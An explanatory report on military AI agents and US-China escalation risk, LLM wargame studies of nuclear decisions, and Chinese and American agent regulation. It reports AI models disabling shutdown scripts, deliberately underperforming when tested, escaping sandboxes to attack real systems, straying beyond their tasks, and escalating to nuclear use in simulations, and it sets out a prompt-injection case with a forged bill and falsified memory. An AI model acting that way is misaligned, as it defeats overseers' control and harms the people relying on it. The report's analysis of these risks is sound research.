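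The Department of War launched Agent Network on 25 June, according to MeriTalk. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network's agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". US Pacific Command, which would run any American operation around Taiwan, is one of the three regional commands working on it. The department says the network does not select or strike targets by itself, and that testing will continue throughout development and fielding. The launch therefore doesn't show that commanders already rely on it.

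The Autonomous Warfare Command is further off, with a target date of 1 October 2027. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a four-star command that would expand the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. A small Pentagon office is preparing for it, but the command "remains a concept", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it without Congress, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander and some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon wants to choose a nominee by early January. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) says the Army's own list includes autonomous artillery and missiles,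 combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, all for fielding by fiscal 2028. These are orders to buy equipment, most of which has yet to arrive.

Much less is public about China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is an outside analyst's account of a goal, not evidence of which agents Chinese units use. Even a Chinese procurement notice would show only what a unit hoped to buy. An American officer would be unwise to find this lack of information reassuring, and a Chinese officer who reads Hegseth's memo will probably assume that the Americans are further along than they are.

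In their war, Ukraine and Russia have both fielded software that selects targets and directs force, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### How a crisis could escalate

Speed alone could make a crisis worse. If Pacific Command can have a list of options seconds after a ship moves, Chinese commanders have a reason to act before the Americans choose one, and American commanders have the same reason if the PLA gains this ability first. Both sides want this speed, but the evidence that it leads to rash decisions comes mainly from a simulation in which a deadline made one model far more aggressive. In principle, faster planning could instead give commanders more time to think. If a commander used to wait six hours for options and then had two hours to choose, agents that prepare the options at once would leave all eight hours to examine them. That works only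 if superiors don't shorten the deadline, but Hegseth has told officials to measure how fast AI projects move.

The risk of blaming the wrong party for an attack is much better supported by evidence, because that has nearly happened. Hugging Face spent days not knowing whose agents had attacked it, and Australia didn't know for weeks that anyone had breached the Medicare portal. Finding ARTEX on a network wouldn't identify the attacker, because so many different groups use it. An accident or a third party's attack could therefore look like the start of a war. A quick admission from the company or agency responsible would help, but only if it knows what its agents did. Otherwise, the best evidence is the victim's own network logs, and a government has to be willing to wait for someone to read them.

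Two automated defences could also provoke each other. One side's agent might disable any computer that attacks its network, and the other side's agent might treat that as an attack and do the same. If each response is 20% stronger than the last, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original act and the thirtieth about 237 times. At one response every twelve seconds, the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, thirty responses would take six minutes. If each response is instead 20% weaker than the last, the thirtieth is about a thousandth as strong as the original act.

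Restraint by one side isn't enough to stop the spiral. If the Americans respond with 10% less force than they face and the Chinese with 30% more, the force still grows by 17% each full round (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). A fixed ceiling on what software may do without a person's approval is safer, because it applies no matter what the other side does. This route to escalation is so far theoretical, and the numbers are only an illustration.

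Commanders could also let AI make their decisions for them. Liao worries that officers under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, point out that researchers have seen such over-reliance in other fields, and that if people carry out an AI's proposals with little thought, the AI is in effect making the decisions. Officers could guard against this by writing down their own assessment before they see the AI's, and by asking it the same question several times.

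The last danger is espionage. In early July 2026, up to eight agents spent four days inside Taiwanese government networks, in an attack that the Israeli security company Dream described as nearly autonomous. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not identify the model. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by agents but named no culprit and reported no disruption.

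Lee counts such operations as espionage as long as the hackers switch nothing off. But the access a spy needs to study a power grid is often enough to turn it off. Defenders who find an agent there during a crisis can't tell whether it was sent to spy or to sabotage, and an agent told to collect anything valuable may break into a power company that no one chose as a target. The agent's operators could prevent that by blocking certain networks in its software, so that the agent can't reason its way past the rule. Energy companies can keep the computers that run the grid off their office networks, which protects those computers whatever the intruder intended.

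### What the simulations found

Rivera and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2024. Eight agents, all running on the same model, each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, most did so even from the calm start, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the design to more realistic conflict zones.

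Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, doubted that the problem was so serious. They repeated the calm scenario with one small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, and ran it ten times for each change they tried. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking the model to think about ways to calm the situation before it acted cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. It also cut the number of nuclear actions across the ten runs from about six to none.

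This helps anyone who wants a calmer adviser, but it also suggests that a few words could make one more aggressive, and a commander who wants to look tough might choose them. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims.

The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents,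 the software occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and the rival couldn't tell that the change was accidental.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic strikes on the other's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those games GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident escalated to all-out war.

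Models recommended nuclear use far less often in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four American and four Chinese models on 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation. Threats were more common. The lowest and highest shares of answers choosing either a nuclear threat or nuclear use both came from Chinese models, Baidu's ERNIE (8%) and Z.ai's GLM (23%).

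The share also varied by country, averaging 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some countries do threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

The more worrying result for a commander is that the same model often contradicted itself. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek this happened on 42%. An officer who asks only once sees one confident recommendation and doesn't know that asking again could produce a different one.

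### Why a model playing a leader is weak evidence

The models in Payne's study used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, while those in Jensen's study almost never recommended using them, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. The rules explain much of the difference. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough won outright, so a side could only lose by conceding. Models that refused to back down may have been playing the game well, but a real president would not gain territory for using a nuclear weapon. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no winner and always offered "no escalation" as an answer.

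The list of options also limits what a study can find. In the Taiwan exercise in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), the model playing the United States chooses from a prepared list that goes as far as military operations against China. Real leaders can stall, call an ally or propose something new. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions.

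A model playing a leader writes what fits the role, which it learned from human writing that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy. It has no real cities at stake, and Payne suggests that the models may have treated battlefield nuclear weapons as usable because they feel no fear. He also allows that the human taboo against using these weapons might be weaker than it looks, since nobody has seen it under that much pressure. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and the models he used are now several versions old.

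Few studies compare models with people. In a US-China wargame that Lamparth and colleagues ran in 2024, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, according to Payne's summary. But neither government has proposed letting a model make a president's decisions. Officers are more likely to consult an agent, so a useful experiment would give the same crisis to officers with and without one and compare their decisions. The existing simulations show only that a model's advice can change with a deadline, with a one-sentence change in framing, or when the same scenario is run again.

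### Eight hours in the Taiwan Strait

The routes to escalation can combine. In this invented example, China is holding a naval exercise near Taiwan that it announced weeks ago.

**1 a.m.** A criminal gang in a third country is using agents, built on a downloaded Chinese model, to rob a Taiwanese electricity company. An agent looking for bank passwords strays into the network that controls the grid and cuts off a substation. A military radar nearby goes dark for twenty minutes until its generator starts. *The gang could have limited the agent's access, and the company could have kept the two networks apart.*

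In a hypothetical case, at 2 a.m. during a Chinese military exercise, an American agent that scans incoming reports puts the chance that China is starting a blockade of Taiwan at 80%. It began with a 1% chance on any night of an exercise, or odds of 1 to 99. It then treated a power cut and a radar failure as each 20 times as likely on the night of a blockade, which raised the odds to 400 to 99. But the power cut caused the radar failure, so the two should count as one piece of evidence, which gives odds of 20 to 99, or about 17%. The analyst on duty could find the error with one call to Taiwan, but has forty other alerts and passes the warning on.

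**3 a.m.** The American commander picks the mildest of three suggested options and sends two destroyers and some surveillance aircraft towards the strait. *The commander could ask what the 80% rests on, or have someone tell Beijing why the ships are moving.*

**4 a.m.** Chinese software notes that American ships set off two hours after a blackout, and rates it likely that Washington is using the blackout as a pretext to break up the exercise. The Chinese commander has until the ships arrive to respond, and approves the top recommendation, which is to jam the aircraft's communications. *The commander could wait, or call.*

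At 5 a.m., the aircraft's defensive software jams back, the Chinese system increases its power, and within minutes both sides have lost contact with their drones. Nobody approved any of these steps, and a limit on automatic jamming would have stopped them. A Chinese drone flies on towards a destroyer, whose captain has about a minute to decide whether it is lost or attacking. The captain could hold fire, but shoots the drone down.

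**6 a.m.** Each capital has an account in which the other side acted first, and agents are offering both of them targets. In Taiwan, engineers reading the electricity company's logs discover that the intruder had spent nine days copying payroll files, which is what a thief would do. Their report reaches Washington at 9 a.m. *The last chance is for two leaders to do nothing for three hours.*

Human staff could have made most of these mistakes, including the double counting. The agents made them faster, and the 80% looked like the result of a calculation, so people were less inclined to question it. Early on, a phone call could have stopped the escalation, but by 6 a.m. a president would have to leave an apparent attack unanswered to stop it.

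### Is a human always involved?

In that example, people made every decision to move ships or fire a weapon. It would probably satisfy the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November, which Treasury Secretary Bessent described as requiring that humans always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such a rule would forbid some dangerous things, above all a machine launching an attack by itself. It doesn't address the quality of the information people base their decisions on, automatic defences that nobody thinks of as decisions, or criminals. The case for the rule is clearest for nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will control their use, according to Jensen and colleagues.

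For non-nuclear weapons, American policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" for each use of force, according to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), written by a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the relevant directive in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some of these weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before use. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the directive. In June Trump ordered an updated version.

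An American diplomat could therefore say sincerely that a human was involved when an officer had switched on the weapon hours earlier. This latitude has a military reason. In Ukraine, jamming has cut the links between pilots and drones, and a weapon that needs human approval to fire is useless without a link. Officials in Beijing might take the same words to mean that a person approves every shot, so the two governments could agree on the phrase but disagree about what it requires.

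Even real approval can turn into a formality. A tool like ARTEX issues a command every two or three seconds, too fast for anyone to check each one, so a person approves a plan and trusts the rest. A targeting officer who gets 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each. If agreeing takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, the officer will mostly agree, and will know about each target only what the agent put in its summary. Supervisors could test the officer's review by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong. If the officer approves 90 out of 100 of those, human review is catching only one error in ten.

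Companies have tried to add their own limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use them for any purpose it deemed lawful and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The directive allows so much that the Pentagon could deem many uses lawful.

### Could agents make a crisis less likely?

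Agents could plausibly help keep the peace. They can read far more than a human staff can, and they don't get tired or angry. An agent with access to the electricity company's logs might have identified the thief by 2 a.m. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in a similar way, to read the logs of a break-in to its own systems. Agents could also look for signs that a military exercise is only an exercise, for instance that nobody is moving fuel, blood supplies or hospital ships. They could also prepare the argument against whatever option a general seems to prefer, which junior officers may be reluctant to do.

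The simulations partly support this case. In one of Payne's games, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the same kind of spiral but escalated sharply, on the grounds that backing down would look weak. An agent that recognises the danger may still not recommend restraint, though Elbaum and Panter found that instructions can help a good deal.

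When an event is rare, even an accurate warning agent will raise mostly false alarms. An agent that watches for signs of a blockade, examines a thousand events a year and wrongly flags 1% of them will raise ten false alarms a year. People have to dismiss these without getting so used to them that they dismiss a real one. American and Chinese interests in warning largely coincide, because a false alarm in Beijing endangers Americans too. The United States would be safer if the PLA's warning software were accurate, but its policy of keeping good chips and models out of China could make that software less accurate.

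### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particularly harmful arms. A group of government experts has two years to write the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not immediately ordered negotiations on a binding treaty, which 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before.

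The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the softened wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. A text that Washington and Beijing both accept will probably restrict them less than those countries wanted.

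The experts' definition of an autonomous weapon will matter as much as the legal form. A definition that covers only drones and missiles would leave out an agent that picks targets and gives an officer the list. CSIS argues that the American military's definition should extend to the software that selects targets and directs force, and the same argument applies in Geneva. In the Taiwan example, rules on weapons would at most have affected the drone, because the agent that reported an 80% chance of a blockade and the agent that cut the power were not weapons.

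## How does China regulate agents?

China is writing rules for civilian agents that do office work, screen loans and pay bills. Its main policy, the Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026, doesn't bind companies. For now, companies that build agents must obey older laws on data, cybersecurity and consumer protection, plus new measures on AI services that imitate people. A mandatory safety standard for agents should follow around the end of 2027.

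### What the Implementation Opinions ask for

An official at the Cyberspace Administration of China said in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents have made work and daily life much easier, but that their autonomy and wide permissions also cause privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The Implementation Opinions are therefore partly a safety policy and partly an industrial one. Half of their 38 points name areas where the government wants more agents.

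Point 6 of the Opinions sorts decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides by itself and the final say over it, and the agent must not go beyond what they authorised. The Opinions don't list which decisions belong in each class. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports comments by Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry. He said this was the first national document to draw a line between the user's authority and the agent's, and described the final say as a right of veto.

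The Opinions also call for tools that detect abnormal behaviour, so that people can step in, block the agent and repair the damage. The full translation by Geopolitechs contains an instruction to develop such tools, with no penalty for companies that lack them, although Outlook India presents it as a requirement on developers. Much of the safety section is worded similarly. For important uses, for example, the government wants to "explore" blockchain records that would let investigators trace what an agent did.

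How strictly the authorities treat an agent depends on where people use it. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide which uses to allow. They can require companies to file details of the product, have it tested and recall it if it proves unsafe. For entertainment and office work, companies assess their own agents and report information about them, while the platforms that distribute agents police the agents they carry.

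The 19 areas of use range from scientific research to bidding for public contracts. The three bodies want agents to balance power grids, catch credit card fraud and diagnose crop pests. They also want agents to help courts review evidence and draft legal documents, help officials process applications, and help online platforms with "public opinion guidance". Several of the 19 areas, such as healthcare and public security, are ones where mistakes do the most harm and where one would expect the strictest controls. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics that has translated the document, gives the intended order as "from the easy to the difficult". Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

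### An agent that pays bills and files medical claims

Suppose a retired teacher in Chengdu, Mrs Luo, has an agent that pays her household bills and claims back her medical costs. Its makers would have to decide themselves how much control she keeps over each decision. They could let it read bills, match receipts to clinic visits and fill in claim forms without asking. It would need Mrs Luo's authorisation to pay a bill or submit a claim, though she could give standing authorisation, for example to pay electricity bills of up to 400 yuan a month. Only she could change the bank account that receives her refunds.

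If the electricity bill comes to 520 yuan in a hot August, the agent has to ask the user before paying it, even though the bill is genuine and she would certainly say yes.

The final say is harder to build into an agent. A veto is of little use after a payment has gone through, so the agent might have to announce each payment a day ahead. A claim is easier to withdraw, so a message after the agent files it might be enough. The Opinions leave these choices to the designers.

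Suppose a criminal emails Mrs Luo a forged bill, with hidden text that gives the agent a false new account number for the electricity company. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a law firm's note on the Opinions, lists hidden instructions in emails and PDF files among the common risks. Software could detect that the account differs from the one in the last twelve payments, block the payment and suspend the agent's access to the bank. Recovery includes both getting the money back and correcting the agent's memory, which may still hold the false number and would then misdirect next month's payment too.

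It is unclear which set of controls would apply to this agent. The Opinions mention bill payment alongside shopping and navigation as a consumer convenience, which points to self-assessment. But healthcare is one of four fields for which they support mandatory standards, and a claim contains health data. The second part of the law firm's note, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, suggests that companies grade their own agents on four levels, with those that only summarise documents at the bottom and those that pay automatically or give medical advice at the top. On that scale, the bill payments are riskier than the claims. For payments, the firm also recommends requiring a second authorisation or having a person carry out the step. Mrs Luo would then have to confirm every bill, so the agent would save her much less trouble.

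If an agent pays a criminal, existing law already applies. According to Mondaq, a company that gave its agent too much access, or left out an approval step, can be penalised for mishandling data and face claims for breach of contract or damages. A company that can't show who authorised a payment may also lose a dispute over it for lack of evidence.

### Which rules are binding?

The Opinions are a policy document with no effective date. Separate measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and some software vendors' compliance notes mistakenly give that date as the day enforcement of the Opinions began.

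| Document | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Measures on human-like AI services | Issued April 2026, in force 15 July | Binding |
| Implementation Opinions | 8 May 2026 | Government policy, not binding on companies |
| Mandatory standard on agent security | Ordered 27 June 2026, due about December 2027 | Binding once in force |
| Security guidelines for deploying and using agents | 1 July 2026 | Guidance |
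| Security requirements for interaction between agents | Draft, 29 July 2026 | Draft guidance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Guidance |
| Industry pledge | 4 November 2026 | Voluntary |

TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity standards, is responsible for most of the technical documents. Its July guidelines are for organisations that deploy or use agents built on large models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. The draft from the end of July covers how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), Chinese AI rules have so far focused on content and training data, and these documents would extend them to systems that act.

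### Why Doubao and Qwen closed their agents

The measures on human-like services apply to AI that imitates a person's character and way of speaking "to provide sustained emotional interaction" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). They exclude customer service, workplace assistants, and tools for education and research, unless these also form an emotional bond with the user. Companies must prevent addiction, verify the identities of minors and review content strictly.

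In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users that they were closing the agent features of Doubao and Qwen. Alibaba planned to switch off Qwen's human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. ByteDance closed Doubao's agent feature on 15 July and let users view and export their old conversations until 15 October.

Many of these "agents" were characters. A user could give the chatbot a name, a personality and a tone, and have it act as a tutor or companion. The Opinions' definition of an agent includes carrying out actions, so a companion that only talks does not meet it. Reports that China had shut down its AI agents in July could therefore easily have misled readers.

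Neither app had to close everything, because the measures regulate companions without banning them and don't cover many of the other uses. Doubao's notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason and didn't mention the rules, so the evidence for a connection is the timing. Liu Dingding, an internet analyst quoted by Ma and Zhang, thinks the companies wanted to prevent abuse by third parties and spend less on features that earned little. Checking every user-made character would probably have cost more than the feature was worth. Some users complained on the social network Weibo that they were losing long-standing companions.

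### Framework 3.0 on loss of control

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. It prepared the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework lists risks and suggests countermeasures.

Loss of control has been in the catalogue from the start, but earlier versions treated it as a future possibility. The 2024 version did not rule out that AI might one day obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence, according to Outlook India. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes incidents that have already happened. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts and models that deliberately did badly when they recognised a test. It also describes models that broke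 out of isolation and attacked real external systems to improve their test scores. The framework names no company, but the last description fits the Hugging Face intrusion.

The framework lists four kinds of risk specific to agents. Agents can misuse identities and permissions, plan badly or pursue a goal that an attacker has planted, call tools that someone has tampered with, and keep memories that an attacker can falsify or steal. Mrs Luo's forged bill would combine a planted goal with a falsified memory. The framework separately warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack other systems, in severe cases causing widespread incidents without warning.

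A columnist in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* compares an appendix on managing agents to a personnel policy. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk actions. When operators retire an agent, they cancel its credentials and end any processes still running. This last step is easy to forget, and an intruder could use an abandoned agent that still has a password.

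The framework also counts "certain countries" cutting off chips and software through export controls as a safety risk of AI itself, which may surprise American negotiators. It names no country, but the description fits the American controls. If Washington proposed talks about the risks in this framework, Beijing could reasonably reply that export controls are one of them.

The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expected the Chinese system to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the American system would. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 was looking for organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

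### The mandatory standard and the pledge

Their expectation was partly met in June, when the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) ordered a mandatory national standard called "Basic security requirements for agent applications". It is the first of 29 projects listed in SAC's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The drafters have 18 months, until about the end of December 2027, which is the longest schedule on the list. The notice orders an English translation only for this standard.

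The CAC is in charge of the standard, and the named drafters are the state-owned phone company China Mobile, a government standards institute and the national computer emergency centre. None of the companies behind China's best-known agents is among them, though the notice tells the drafters to consult widely. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

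The standard matters more than the other documents because Chinese law forbids companies to sell or provide products and services that fail a mandatory standard. Its effect will depend on details the drafters have yet to settle. Companies could easily meet a requirement for "appropriate" permissions on paper, whereas a laboratory could test whether an agent refuses to pay an account for the first time until the user confirms the payment.

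On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance's Douyin, launched a pledge with eight measures at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. They promise to assess risks, monitor agents as they run and install circuit breakers that stop an agent when it behaves abnormally, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). They also promise to guard against agents that flatter or manipulate users. The pledge seems narrower than the Opinions on user control, because it gives users final control over "important matters", whereas the Opinions give them the last word on an agent's autonomous decisions in general. Under the pledge, a company could argue that a 30-yuan phone bill isn't important enough to require the user's final say.

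The Opinions set out plans for a system of standards, research into regulations, and mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security, but give no deadlines. AI Plus runs to 2030, but its figure for that year is an adoption target. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Until that work produces a law, the firmest date for agents is the end of 2027.

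### Do Chinese experts fear losing control?

Some Chinese experts think the fear is overstated because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. But the CAC treats the problem as current. Wang Lihong, a senior official there, said on 1 September that frontier models escaping sandboxes and attacking real production systems called for particular vigilance. Two weeks later, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. Guo was answering a question about warnings from American researchers and also argued that the UN should lead on AI governance, so he was making a diplomatic case as well as expressing concern.

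Researchers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July described specific risks. Jin Yaochu of Westlake University said many people trust AI too much, although the systems are still fragile and groups of agents can produce dangers that are hard to predict. Concordia AI, which had monitored 47 frontier models, warned that AI was shortening research cycles from years to days, leaving people far less time to review the results. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) also reports a framework from Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua University that sorts the threats into four layers: false information, damage to accounts and devices, harm to society, and harm to the physical environment.

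The two groups disagree mainly about whether the limits will hold. The cases in Framework 3.0 seem to count against the sceptics, because a model that disables its own shutdown script has defeated one of the controls they rely on. The sceptics can answer that the script was badly placed. If a cloud provider cuts off the computing power, or a bank enforces the credit limit, the agent can't remove the control by editing a file on its own machine. The agents that got past OpenAI's sandboxes are harder for the sceptics to answer, because OpenAI had also put its controls outside the model, and those controls failed.

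Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. The ranking matters because officials have limited time and staff. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that the desire to control politically sensitive content had driven China's binding AI rules, and that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk. They also suggest that the party sees AI escaping human control as AI escaping the party's control. If so, even an official who cares little about distant catastrophes has a strong reason to take loss of control seriously.

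### Enforcement in practice

The clearest example of enforcement so far came on 26 June, when Shanghai's internet regulator announced that more than 14,000 non-compliant agents had been removed from platforms there. The Opinions impose no duty to remove agents and the measures on human-like services weren't yet in force, so the regulator must have relied on other rules. According to Ma and Zhang, agents on such platforms have impersonated official bodies, engaged in vulgar role-play, helped with sports gambling and collected personal information without permission. Chinese regulators have policed content in this way for years. The approach works because a few companies run the platforms, and it gives little indication of how the authorities would handle an agent that broke into a hospital's computer systems.

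Chinese officials describe three layers of checks. Companies assess their own systems, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television. But in the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration of China's technical support centre said there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A company could therefore assess itself honestly, pass the outside check and still release an agent that obeys text hidden in a forged bill.

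Agents that people run on their own computers are even harder to regulate. No platform can remove a copy of OpenClaw from someone's laptop, and TC260 admits that nobody can repair every copy of an open model at once. Regulators could instead put pressure on the services agents need, for example by telling banks to refuse payments from unregistered agents. That would require a registration platform, which the Opinions only propose exploring.

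Beijing can also act without any rules on agents. It used its powers over foreign investment to order Meta to give up Manus. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several major products came out soon after the rules took effect that August. Makers of medical or financial agents might wait for the mandatory standard in the same way, but they have a strong reason not to, because in 2026 the government is pressing every industry to adopt AI.

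## How does the United States regulate agents?

Congress has passed no law written for AI agents and no general law on AI safety. A company whose agent misbehaves is subject to the same laws on hacking, fraud, privacy and negligence as everyone else. *AI Legislative Status*, a summer 2026 summary by the law firm Buchanan, says the only AI bill the current Congress had passed makes it a crime to share deepfakes and "revenge porn". Voluntary standards from NIST and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies cover some of what federal law leaves out. The binding rules come from the states and apply to the developers of the largest models.

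### Voluntary standards and voluntary tests

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, led by its testing centre, CAISI. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), published by ANSI, which coordinates American standards, lists three strands. NIST will help industry write standards for agents and keep the United States influential in international standards bodies. It will support open-source protocols, which agents use to communicate. It will also fund research on agents' security and on agent identity, meaning ways for a website to tell which agent is connecting and on whose behalf.

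NIST's first documents on agents set no requirements. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST took comments on agent security until 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity until 2 April. NIST also announced listening sessions on what stops organisations, including banks, from adopting AI. Any resulting standards will be voluntary, but Pillsbury expects them to influence government purchasing and supervision. For example, a bank examiner could ask whether a bank's agents follow NIST's guidance, and a judge could consult it when deciding whether a company had been negligent.

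In September a Democrat and a Republican in the House announced a Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is the proposal most directly about agents, and it too relies on guidelines.

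Testing before release is also voluntary, at least formally. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June invites developers to give government agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it rules out any compulsory licence. CAISI has signed agreements with developers to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* (2026). But a company may find it hard to refuse testing, because the government can block exports of its models. Around the start of July the administration lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This ended a standoff that had affected AI politics around the world, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

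### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House now lists SpaceX in xAI's place. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

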